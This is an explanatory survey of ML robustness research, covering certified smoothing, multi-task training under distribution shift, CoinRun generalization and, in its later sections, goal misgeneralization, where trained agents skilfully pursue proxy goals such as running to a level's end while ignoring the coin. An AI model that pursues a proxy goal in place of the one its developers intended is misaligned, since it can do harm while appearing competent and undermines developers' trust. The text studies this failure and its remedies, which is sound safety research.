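Even the mildest noise lowered accuracy on undisturbed photographs by about nine percentage points compared with an ordinary ResNet-50. But an attacker who can move the image by 0.5 can often reduce an ordinary classifier's accuracy to almost zero, while the smoothed classifier was guaranteed to keep 49% accuracy, apart from the small chance of error in each certificate.

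More noise widens the radius only if the classifier can still recognize the image. In the road-sign example, doubling s to 1.0 gives a radius above 0.64 only if "stop" still wins at least 74% of the votes. The best noise level varies from image to image, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) trains a second model to choose it. A small disturbance might change this choice, so the method smooths the second model too and certifies the smaller of the two radii.

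On ImageNet, their system had a certified accuracy of 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2.0. In their comparison, an existing system scored 64.4% and 0% with s fixed at 0.5, and 47.8% and 24.0% with s fixed at 1.0. Choosing the noise for each image gave useful certificates at both radii, but certified accuracy at each was lower than with the better fixed setting.

### Removing the noise before classifying

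Developers can also keep an ordinary classifier and put a denoising model in front of it. The proof still applies because the two models together form a single classifier. An early version from 2020 reached 33% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised this to 71.1% by using a publicly available diffusion model as the denoiser and an existing classifier, without retraining either.

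Diffusion models normally remove noise in many small steps, but Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers did better when the model estimated the clean image in one step. They suggest that each further step destroys some information about the original photograph. Part of their improvement came from a strong classifier, trained on extra data, that scored 88.6% on ordinary photographs. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same method with a classifier that scored 81.35% reached a certified accuracy of 61.0% at radius 0.5.

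The denoiser also creates a distribution shift. It estimates the noise imperfectly, so the classifier receives images that differ from the clean photographs it was trained on, and the difference grows with the noise level. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) treated this with a form of data augmentation. They searched for noise patterns that produced the denoised images on which the classifier performed worst, then trained the classifier on those images. At radius 1.5, certified accuracy was 56%, compared with 49% after training on images with ordinary random noise and 40% with no further training.

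Lei and colleagues instead trained one network to denoise and classify in a single pass. The table compares these methods on ImageNet, using the best noise level for each column.

| Method | Test images | No disturbance | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 500 | 67% | 49% | 37% | 29% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 1,000 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% |
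| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 500 | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 100 | 79% | 74% | 64% | 56% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest certified accuracies, but they used only 100 test images, so their 74% has a margin of error of about nine points. It may be no better than the 71.1% from 2022. Their lead at radius 1.5 is too large to be sampling error.

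Two papers from May 2026 did not exceed the accuracy of the diffusion-based methods. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% at radius 1.5 without a denoiser. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method that is 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion-based ones but less accurate on ImageNet.

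### Stable answers can be wrong

The radius measures how stable an answer is, whether or not the answer is correct. Suppose the German-trained sign reader is shown a British sign that Germany does not use, and assigns the same wrong meaning to 99% of the noisy copies. With s = 0.5, the radius is 1.16, larger than the radius for the correctly read stop sign. Calculating the radius does not require the correct label, so the method can certify new inputs in deployment but cannot detect this mistake.

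Certified accuracy requires labels and is an average over a particular test set. The hybrid-convolution method scored 61.9% at radius 0.5 on chest X-rays from one public collection. At a new hospital, the certificate for each X-ray would remain valid, but the share of correct answers could be much lower.

The guarantee also covers only small distances. Brightening every value in an ImageNet photograph by one level out of 255 moves it by √150,528 / 255, or about 1.52. That change is too small to notice, but it is already outside a radius of 1.5. Fog changes most of the values by far more, so the theorem does not cover a foggy sign.

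Researchers have extended smoothing to other kinds of noise and other distance measures. The developer still has to define the disturbance mathematically before anyone can certify a model against it. Ashmore and colleagues saw a less strict form of this difficulty in augmentation.

### Cheaper certificates

Certification took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that, at that level of sampling, certifying 50,000 images would take more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Denoising can add to this time. Lei and colleagues measured 52 minutes per image for one diffusion-based method, compared with 1 minute 41 seconds for their most accurate network. Lin and colleagues avoid most of the repeated runs by treating the network as approximately linear around each input. They report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices, but the accuracy of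 their vote estimate depends on how accurate that approximation is.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, instead weaken the guarantee. They approve or reject each answer with a test that takes little computation, and set its threshold using a sample of unlabelled inputs. In their ImageNet experiment, at a radius of 0.14, the test approved 56.1% of images and needed 51 runs of the network per image. Ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% but needed 2,000 runs per image.

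The test that needs less computation limits errors only on average. In the reported setting, at most 5% of future inputs should be both approved and given an answer that a disturbance has changed. This limit also requires the sample to come from the same distribution as the undisturbed deployment inputs. If a hospital replaces its scanner, the limit may no longer hold until someone collects a new sample, whereas the original certificates do not depend on where an image came from.

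## Vision networks trained on several tasks at once

A smoothed classifier may still base its stable answers on the wrong features of an image. Suppose most stop signs in the German photographs stand in front of buildings. A network trained only to name the sign can use the buildings as a clue, and may then do worse on country roads. If it must also outline the sign and estimate its distance, the buildings help much less, so it is more likely to learn features of the sign itself. Researchers use multi-task learning in the hope that a feature useful for several tasks is less likely to be specific to one dataset.

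As in Caruana's networks, all the tasks use the same intermediate values. A shared network, the backbone, computes them, and each task has a smaller network of its own, called a head. Write F for the backbone, D_c for the head of task c and y_c for that task's correct answer. Then

loss on task c = ℓ(D_c(F(x)), y_c)

The total loss is again a weighted sum, with a weight λ_c for each task. The weights matter partly because tasks measure error in different units. If the loss is 0.6 for naming objects and 20 for estimating distances, the distance loss would dominate an equally weighted sum. *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning*, a survey by Yu, Dai and colleagues (2024), treats even a penalty on large network parameters as an artificial extra task, since it also steers training toward some models over others.

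### Attacks on one task and on several

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether training on extra tasks protects a network from adversarial attacks. They used 11 tasks on Taskonomy, a collection of indoor photographs. The tasks included depth, edges and semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to. For each main task, they trained one network on that task alone and ten that each added one of the other tasks, for a total of 110 two-task networks. The main task had a weight of 1 and the extra task a weight of 0.1 or 0.01. The attacker targeted only the main task and could change each pixel value by up to 4 levels out of 255.

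The two-task network did better than the single-task one in 70 of 110 cases on clean photographs and in 90 of 110 under attack. The average improvement was 4.7% on clean photographs and 10.2% under attack. The effect depended heavily on the extra task. Adding a depth task improved segmentation under attack by 45%, while adding a task about lighting made one kind of depth estimate 17% worse.

These percentages are relative to very low scores. On Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, a network trained only on segmentation scored 48.6 out of 100 on clean images and 10.2 under a strong attack. A network with extra tasks scored 11.2 under the same attack. Extra tasks also helped when Mao and colleagues trained on attacked images, raising the segmentation score under one of the strongest attacks from 17.1 to 19.5.

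Mao and colleagues also offered a theory. An attacker follows the gradient of the loss, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the error fastest. When the attacker targets M equally weighted tasks together, the joint gradient is the average of M gradients, and these partly cancel if they point in different directions. If the gradients have equal average size and every pair has correlation ρ, the model's vulnerability relative to a single task is

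√[(1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M]

For four tasks, the formula gives 0.5 if the tasks are unrelated, 0.79 if their correlation is 0.5, and 1, meaning no protection, if they are perfectly correlated. The formula assumes an attacker who wants to increase the errors on all the tasks together, so it does not explain the results for the 110 networks, where the attacker targeted only one task.

In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022) repeated the work on a larger scale, with 935 multi-task models trained on the same 11 tasks. They confirmed the earlier conclusions for attacks that limit the total Euclidean change to the image. For attacks that limit the change to each pixel value, extra tasks did not reliably help once the limit exceeded 4 levels out of 255, the limit in Mao and colleagues' main experiment. Larger networks did worse still, with 80% of the multi-task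 models built on ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts when the attacker targeted one task.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the two teams measured robustness. Mao and colleagues compared scores under attack, whereas Ghamizi and colleagues compared the relative increase in error:

vulnerability = (error under attack − clean error) / clean error

Suppose an attack raises one model's error from 10% to 40% and another's from 20% to 50%. Their vulnerabilities are 3 and 1.5, so the second model counts as more robust, although it makes more mistakes with and without the attack. An extra task that improves clean accuracy can therefore make a model look more vulnerable on this measure.

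Ghamizi and colleagues then looked for ways to recover the benefit. Giving vulnerable tasks less weight greatly improved robustness to a standard attack, but the improvement disappeared against attacks that adapted to the weights. Choosing the tasks carefully did work. They concluded that the number of tasks matters less than how vulnerable each added task is, and found that models that needed less compute could be used to predict which combinations would be robust. *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks* (2023), however, found that attacks on one task carried over to others more often when the tasks shared more of the network.

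*GAT* (2023) reports that combining extra tasks with adversarial training raised a chest X-ray model's score under attack from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 83%.

### From clear daylight to fog and night

Resistance to attack is only indirect evidence about deployment, where the usual problem is a change in conditions. In *SHIFT*, Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of such changes with a driving dataset made in a simulator that can vary the weather and the time of day. They trained networks on 5,000 images from clear daytime scenes and tested them in cloud, fog and rain, at dawn or dusk, and at night. The networks covered all 15 possible combinations of four tasks: semantic segmentation, depth estimation, instance segmentation (outlining each vehicle separately) and optical flow (measuring how far each pixel moves between two frames).

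The table compares networks trained on one task with a network trained on segmentation, depth and instance segmentation together. The "other conditions" columns show averages over all conditions not used in training.

| Task | Alone, clear day | Alone, other conditions | Together, clear day | Together, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic segmentation (higher is better) | 69.1 | 24.9 | 75.0 | 42.7 |
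| Depth error (lower is better) | 17.8 | 49.6 | 16.0 | 34.7 |
| Instance segmentation (higher is better) | 63.9 | 34.2 | 65.0 | 36.4 |

Sun and colleagues report the improvements in other conditions as 71.6%, 42.8% and 6.3%. The 42.8% is for depth and comes from dividing the old error by the new one; the error itself fell by 30%. For semantic segmentation, the gap between clear days and other conditions narrowed from 44.2 points to 32.3, because the score rose by 17.8 points in the other conditions and by 5.9 on clear days.

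The results were different for optical flow, which no combination of tasks improved in the new conditions. A network trained only on optical flow had an average error of 6.0 pixels on clear days and 8.6 in the new conditions. Adding instance segmentation raised the errors to 9.8 and 10.6. The gap shrank from 2.6 pixels to 0.8, but only because the clear-day error rose more. Sun and colleagues suggest that a task that compares two frames needs different features from tasks that use one.

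Large losses remained even where extra tasks helped. With every combination of tasks, both kinds of segmentation lost about 40% or more of their clear-day score, and the depth error roughly doubled at best. The three-task network's semantic segmentation score fell from 75.0 on clear days to 20.5 at night, too low for a car to rely on.

Adding more tasks did not always improve results. Semantic segmentation scored highest in the new conditions, at 45.1, when instance segmentation was the only other task. Sun and colleagues think instance segmentation helps because the network has to both find objects and outline them.

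The multi-task results all come from simulation, and each combination has a single figure with no estimate of how much it would vary between training runs. That estimate matters because D'Amour and colleagues found that networks differing only in their random seed can behave differently under new conditions. For networks trained on a single task, Sun and colleagues compared results in their simulator with results on real driving photographs, and the methods ranked similarly on both.

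### When extra tasks do harm

Optical flow's decline is an example of negative transfer, in which a model does worse on a task after joint training than after training on that task alone. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied negative transfer in *ForkMerge* using DomainNet, a collection of about 600,000 images of 345 kinds of object in six styles, including photographs, paintings and quick line drawings. They treated recognition in each style as a separate task. These tasks have the same labels and differ only in their images, so the experiment tests mixing datasets as much as mixing objectives.

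When two styles were weighted equally, adding the second reduced accuracy on the first in 23 of 30 pairings. Training on all six styles together reduced accuracy on quick drawings from 73.0% to 50.8%. Negative transfer also occurred between different objectives. On a collection of indoor scenes, joint training improved segmentation and depth estimates but made estimates of surface direction less accurate.

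A common explanation is that the tasks' gradients conflict, so a step that improves one task worsens another. Jiang and colleagues found no strong link between such conflicts and the final result. An ordinary penalty on large weights also conflicts with the main task, but it can help by keeping the network from fitting accidental details.

A change in the training mix explained the results better. Giving the extra task a weight of λ in effect trains the network on a mixture in which that task's share is λ/(1 + λ), or half when λ is 1. For paintings, a small share of other styles moved the training mix closer to the test images and improved accuracy, while a large share moved it away and reduced accuracy. For quick drawings, every increase in λ moved the mix further from the test images and made the results worse, so no positive weight would have helped.

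ForkMerge makes two copies of the network at regular intervals. It trains one copy on the main task alone and the other on both the main task and an extra task. It then averages the two copies' weights in whatever proportion scores best on validation images, and continues training from the result. If the extra task only does harm, the second copy's share of the average can fall to zero. On DomainNet, this method kept accuracy on quick drawings at 73.0% and raised the average over the six styles from 69.8% to 71.1%.

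However, the validation images came from the same source as the test images. A developer with no labeled images from deployment could not choose the proportion this way, and validating on German signs might lead them to choose an extra task that reduces performance on British signs.

A network can also learn which answers tend to occur together, and ordinary multi-task training does not prevent it from relying on that pattern. *Generative multitask learning mitigates target-causing confounding* (Makino, Geras and Cho, 2022) gives the example of a network that detects hats and scarves in indoor photographs. People often wear both in winter, so the network may treat a scarf as evidence of a hat and then make mistakes in another season.

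A proposed correction requires no retraining. For each pair of answers, it multiplies the two probabilities the network gives and divides by how common the pair was in training. Suppose 40% of the training photographs show both a hat and a scarf, 40% show neither, 10% show only a hat and 10% show only a scarf. For a new photograph, the network gives a hat a probability of 45% and a scarf 10%. Without the correction, the answer is no hat. With it, "neither" scores 0.55 × 0.90 / 0.40 = 1.24 and "hat only" scores 0.45 × 0.90 / 0.10 = 4.05, so the answer changes to a hat.

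If the mix is the same in deployment as in training, the correction discards useful information and reduces accuracy. Makino and colleagues therefore make its strength adjustable, but their main experiments assume the developer already knows the best strength for the new conditions.

### Worst-off groups and limited capacity

As in the fog example, a good average can hide failure on a small group of inputs. In *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy. They began with 1,000 artificial examples, each with one feature that depended on the correct label and one accidental feature that agreed with the label in 900 examples and disagreed in 100. The accidental feature was less noisy, with a variance of 0.1 compared with 0.6, so a model trained only to predict the label tended to rely on it.

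The extra task was to recover the original features after the researchers had added noise with a variance of 1. When a model recovers each feature separately, the best weight for a feature of variance v is

weight = (v + 1) / (v + 2)

This gives 1.6/2.6 = 0.62 for the real feature and 1.1/2.1 = 0.52 for the accidental one. The extra task favors the real feature because that feature varies more, so there is more of it to recover. But a model with plenty of capacity can represent both features and still use the accidental one to predict the label.

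Kulkarni and colleagues therefore limited the total weight that the shared layer could give to the two features. Adding the extra task raised accuracy on the worst group from 64% to 94% when the limit was tight, but lowered it from 48% to 0% when the limit was loose.

The pattern was much weaker on real data. In one test, a network had to tell land birds from water birds in photographs whose backgrounds usually matched the kind of bird. The extra task was to fill in hidden parts of the image. Accuracy on the worst group was 80.1% with or without this task, 82.0% with only a limit on the shared layer's values, and 83.3% with both. These figures varied by three to five points between training runs, so the differences may be due to chance. In a test on abusive online comments, the extra task raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to 58.3% without the limit but only to 53.7% with it. The combination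 did best on both datasets when the researchers used group labels to choose the final model, but the evidence that the limit is necessary comes mainly from the artificial examples.

Pretraining made a much larger difference. All these networks had been pretrained on large general datasets. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained the bird network from scratch, worst-group accuracy was 4.5% with ordinary training and 1.7% with the extra task and the limit. They suggest that the network cannot learn the extra task well from a small dataset, so the task cannot help it learn better features.

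More recent work attaches multi-task components to much larger pretrained vision networks. *Unlocking the Potential of Vision Foundation Models for Multi-Task Dense Prediction* (2026) reports a test of such a system on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. Despite large-scale pretraining, the system's segmentation score fell from 82.3 to 47.5 as Gaussian noise increased from the mildest to the strongest level, and its score for labeling parts of the human body fell from 76.0 to 58.8. Its error in predicting surface direction doubled, from 16.5 on clean images to 33.4 under the strongest noise. The system preserved objects' shapes better than another multi-task design did, but comparing two multi-task systems cannot show how much the extra tasks contributed.

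### Extra information as an input or an output

Developers often have additional information about each image, such as its location or the local climate. They can give it to the network as an input or train the network to predict it. Caruana had to use laboratory results as outputs because new patients' results would arrive too late to be inputs. *In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) compares the two options when the information is available in both training and deployment.

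One of their tasks was to identify land cover, such as grassland, from satellite measurements, with climate data as the extra information. The labeled training data came from outside Africa, and the researchers tested the models both outside and inside Africa. Another task was to recognize cropland in three Midwestern states and then in Indiana and Kentucky, with location and vegetation measurements as the extra information. To use the extra information as an output, they first trained a network to predict it from unlabeled images, then trained the same network on the main task.

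| Use of extra information | Land cover, outside Africa | Land cover, Africa | Cropland, training states | Cropland, new states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | 58.3% | 94.5% | 90.3% |
| As an input | 76.6% | 54.8% | 95.3% | 84.2% |
| As an output | 72.5% | 61.0% | 95.1% | 91.6% |
| Both (In-N-Out) | 77.4% | 61.5% | 95.5% | 91.9% |

In the land-cover test, the first three methods ranked in the opposite order in Africa from their order elsewhere, so a developer who chose by scores outside Africa would have picked the worst of the three for use there. In the cropland test, location data improved the network's accuracy in the states it was trained on but reduced it in other states. When Xie and colleagues used only the vegetation measurements as extra input, accuracy in the new states was 1.5 points higher than with no extra input.

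In a third test, however, which used photographs of celebrities, the extra inputs improved accuracy both on ordinary photographs and on photographs of people wearing hats, which the labeled training data did not include.

The combined method, In-N-Out, uses the information as both an input and a prediction target. One model takes the information as an input and labels additional images from the familiar region, where its predictions are accurate. A second model, pretrained to predict the information, then learns from both the true labels and the generated ones. In deployment, the second model uses only the original image or measurements, so a change in how climate relates to land cover cannot directly affect its predictions.

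Xie and colleagues proved that, for linear models, training a model to predict the extra information as an output gives an expected error no higher than ignoring that information, however the mix of inputs changes. The proof assumes that the main task and the extra information depend on the same small set of input features, and that unlimited unlabeled data are available from both the old and new conditions.

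Unlabeled data from the new conditions was important in practice. In a smaller land-cover experiment, Xie and colleagues varied the source of a fixed number of unlabeled examples. Accuracy in Africa was 57.7% when all the examples came from outside Africa, slightly below the 58.3% with no extra information. It was 59.3% when all came from Africa and 59.8% with an even mix, with margins of error between 1.0 and 1.6 points. For cropland, where the new states were close to the old ones, the source of the unlabeled images made no clear difference.

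## CoinRun: a video game that tests both skill and goal

An image classifier gives a single answer, but a robot or a game-playing program acts many times in a row, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Developers often train such programs, called agents, by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions in an environment, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The agent's learned rule for choosing actions is called its policy. In an unfamiliar environment, an agent may lack the skill to cope, or it may act skillfully but pursue the wrong goal. Researchers have used CoinRun, a simple video game, to study both failures.

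Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, at a time when most researchers trained and tested game-playing agents on the same levels. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles between them kill the character on contact. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps. A program builds each level from a number, so researchers can generate as many levels as they need and keep some for testing.

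### How many levels an agent needs

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. Another agent received a new random level each time it played, about two million in all. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps. The researchers tested the agents on unseen levels from the same generator and repeated the experiment five times. The training and test levels therefore had the same mix of difficulties, so the generalization gap measures only how much an agent overfit its training levels. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by agents with a three-layer network and by agents with a deeper one.

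| Training levels | Three-layer, training levels | Three-layer, new levels | Deeper, training levels | Deeper, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

Agents trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of them but failed on a third of new ones. The three-layer network overfit substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still noticeably with 16,000. Between 100 and 16,000 levels, the gap between its scores on training levels and new levels shrank by 31 points, but about 10 of those points came from a lower training score. The deeper network's training score hardly fell, so its gap narrowed almost entirely because it did better on new levels.

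The number of levels needed depends on the game. In a maze game where agents see only their immediate surroundings, those trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of those mazes but 87.5% of new ones. The gap closed only at about 128,000 mazes. In a harder version of CoinRun, with many coins scattered over platforms, the average training score rose from 10.4 with 1,600 levels to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. A larger training set is usually harder to fit, but Cobbe and colleagues suggest that here it gave agents more levels from which to learn skills useful on the rest.

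### Masks, dropout and random actions

Cobbe and colleagues then fixed the training set at 500 levels, where the deeper network had a gap of about 19 points, and tried several ways to reduce that gap. Their data augmentation covered random rectangles of each image with random colors. Dropout, which switches off some of the network's internal units at random, worked best at a rate of 10%. A penalty on large weights had a larger effect than dropout. Bishop's analysis, described earlier, connects such penalties to input noise.

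The researchers also added randomness to the agent's behavior. In one experiment, they sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one. In another, they gave the agent a larger bonus during training for varying its choices. Both changes helped by similar amounts, and each improved results on new levels more than masks, dropout or the weight penalty did. The comparison is not quite even, because the agents with added randomness trained for 512 million steps and those with the weight penalty for 256 million.

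Random actions probably help because they make memorized sequences of moves unreliable. An agent that has learned to jump at the fortieth step will miss the platform if a random action has delayed it, so it has to respond to what is on the screen. But Cobbe and colleagues cite earlier maze experiments in which similar randomization often failed to prevent memorization, and they expected a smaller benefit in games that are already unpredictable.

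Combining masks, the weight penalty and batch normalization, which rescales the network's internal values, worked only slightly better than using the best of them alone. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that these methods address the same underlying causes. They had little success combining added randomness with the other methods, and could not explain why.

### When training without noise works better

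Noise can also make a task harder to learn. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) wrote small versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout in which they could list every possible situation and calculate the probability of moving from one to another. They added random noise to these probabilities so that, for example, a ghost could occasionally jump to a square it could not normally reach. They then compared two agents in the noisy game, one trained with the noise and one trained without it.

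In several of the 60 game variants, the agent trained without noise scored higher. The same happened with some more meaningful changes. In a test game with teleporting ghosts, agents trained with ordinary, randomly moving ghosts outperformed agents trained with teleporting ones. MIT's *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions* (2025) compares the effect to learning tennis indoors, where a beginner can master the strokes before dealing with wind.

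To explain the effect, Bono and colleagues recorded which actions each agent had tried in which situations, and measured how much the two agents' experience differed:

difference = share of situation-action pairs tried only by the first agent + share tried only by the second

If both agents tried 90% of the pairs, only the first tried 6% and only the second tried 4%, the difference is 10%. On average, the difference was smaller in the games where training without noise worked better. In those games, the agent trained without noise had encountered nearly everything that mattered in the noisy game, and noise had not obscured the results of its actions. Training in the noisy game worked better when that game led to situations that rarely arose without noise, which is consistent with the coverage bound from the first section.

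The evidence for this explanation is moderate. Bono and colleagues report correlations of 0.43 in Pac-Man and 0.26 in Pong between the difference in experience and the difference in reward. Given how they define the reward difference, their explanation implies a negative correlation, but the published correlations are positive. Most of their agents used a table with a value for each situation rather than a neural network, although they report consistent results for a neural-network agent on Pac-Man.

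These findings are compatible with the CoinRun results. Cobbe and colleagues tested agents on new levels, where memorized moves were a handicap. Bono and colleagues trained and tested agents on the same layout, so preventing memorization helped less, and the extra difficulty of learning in noise mattered more.

More recent experiments with neural networks also show noise interfering with learning. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained simulated bodies to walk and run while adding noise to their sensor readings or their actions. Mild sensor noise greatly reduced scores on the two harder tasks, while action noise mattered only when it was stronger. They cite an earlier study that found noise during training did more damage than the same noise at deployment.

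Part of the cause may be loss of plasticity, where a network becomes less able to learn from new data. Resetting the network's weights every 200,000 steps improved scores on the harder tasks, and under sensor noise the benefit of resetting grew with the noise level. On easier tasks, noise sometimes helped preserve plasticity. In the most difficult settings, the main problem was instead that the network's estimates of future reward became unstable.

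A compromise is to add noise gradually. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) began training language-model agents in clean settings, then phased in ambiguous users and faulty tools. This improved results in both noisy and clean tests.

### Moving the coin

In the original CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level. Collecting the coin and running to the end therefore earn the same reward, and you cannot tell from a high score which one the agent has learned to do. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels, and the agents learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

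Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent remains capable in new conditions but acts as if it had a different goal. Running to the end is a proxy goal, which earns the same reward as the intended goal in training but not in deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this experiment to explain the idea.

The 100,000 levels varied in their obstacles but not in the position of the coin. None of the methods that Cobbe and colleagues tested on 500 levels would vary that position. Masks and random actions can make an agent better at crossing a level, but both goals would still earn the same reward. Langosco and colleagues argue that greater skill can make the outcome worse, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one.

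When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents ran past it much less often. More random placement helped further, but the change could be infrequent as long as it separated the two goals. In terms of the coverage bound, the 2% meant that levels with a randomly placed coin were at most 50 times as common in testing as in training, whereas before, this ratio had no finite limit.

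The formal definition of goal misgeneralization has two conditions. The agent must score poorly in the new environment, and a goal must explain its path τ better than a simple rule with no goal does:

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

Here p_agent(τ) is the probability of the path, averaged over policies that each pursue one goal from a list of candidates. p_device(τ) is the average over "devices", simple rules for reacting to what is directly ahead. Langosco and colleagues compared the two on paths they constructed in a small grid world. A path straight to the goal's old position was about eight million times as probable under the goal-directed explanation as under the device explanation. The path of a policy that moved at random when started somewhere new was more probable under the device explanation. The calculation requires a list of plausible goals and becomes impractical in complex environments.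 The definition also does not specify how low the score must be.

### Which proxy an agent learns

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that offer more frequent feedback. In another of their games, agents earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys, even though they could use only half of them.

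A learned goal can be hard to describe precisely. In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the end wall" predict the same behavior unless the agent can pass through the wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept going right. The training method also uses a second component, the critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to it, so the two components had learned different proxies.

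In one maze experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, following color rather than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) ran a larger set of maze experiments and found that shape usually mattered more than color. The features that agents favor may therefore depend on the objects and the network.

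Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes, in one or two stages, and then gave them pairs of objects to choose between. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 90% of unseen pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, even for features that no longer earned a reward. An existing preference could also prevent a new one from forming. If CoinRun agents behave similarly, moving the coin late in training may work less well than moving it from the start.

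Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, without examining the trained network. It tracks a few values, such as how strongly the agent favors a color or a shape, and updates them according to what would have earned reward at each stage. The model predicted preferences well in these small mazes, including for kinds of training history it had not been fitted to. To use this method on a more complex system, developers would first have to work out which features to track.

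### Coins collected by chance

An agent that ignores the coin can still run into it. To measure how often this happens, Langosco and colleagues calculated how many coins an agent would collect if the coins were invisible. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the moved-coin experiment with a different baseline, a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right.

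The trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, and the baseline program collected it in 55.50%. If the baseline played a similar number of levels, the difference of 3.63 points is too large to be sampling error. But we can't conclude from it that the agent was seeking the coin, even in part, because an agent that avoids monsters and lava survives longer and so passes more coins.

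Armstrong and colleagues therefore also watched how the agent behaved. In one level, it missed the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, although the coin was visible behind it and an agent seeking the coin would have turned back.

The baseline also helps judge a proposed remedy. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without rewarding it there. Their proprietary algorithm then proposed two goals consistent with the original training, reaching the coin and reaching the end, and a person could select the correct one. After further training on the selected goal, the agent collected 71.70% of coins and turned back for coins it had missed. This was 36% of the possible improvement over the 55.5% baseline, compared with 8% for the ordinary agent. An agent trained to pursue both goals, without a person choosing between them, collected 65.42%.

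### Average score and worst-case regret

Langosco and colleagues had to know which feature to vary. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a method that searches for revealing levels without knowing the proxy goal in advance. It uses regret, which is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the score the agent actually gets. Write V(π, θ) for the expected score of policy π on level θ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

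regret(π, θ) = (highest V any policy can reach on θ) − V(π, θ)

On a distinguishing level, a policy that is perfect for the proxy goal can fall short on the intended goal by more than some amount d. On a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is perfect for the proxy goal is also perfect for the intended goal. Suppose distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. Real training rarely finds the best possible policy, so suppose also that it stops within ε of the best result.

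The researchers' theorem about ordinary training, which maximizes the average score, is that if α ≤ ε, some policy π satisfies both

training score(π) ≥ best training score − ε

deployment score(π) < best deployment score − βd

and pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment. To prove it, they take a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. On non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing, and on the rest it can lose at most 1 point per level, so its average loss in training is at most α. The theorem establishes that ordinary training can accept such a policy, not that it will produce one.

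Minimax regret training instead looks for the policy whose largest regret, over all available levels, is as small as possible. The corresponding theorem is that if a policy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable value, then

deployment score(π) ≥ best deployment score − ε

for every mix of the available levels. The proof assumes that the policy can tell which level it is in. A perfect policy could then do as well as possible on every level, so the smallest achievable value is zero. The largest regret of the trained policy is therefore at most ε, and its average regret in deployment cannot be larger than that.

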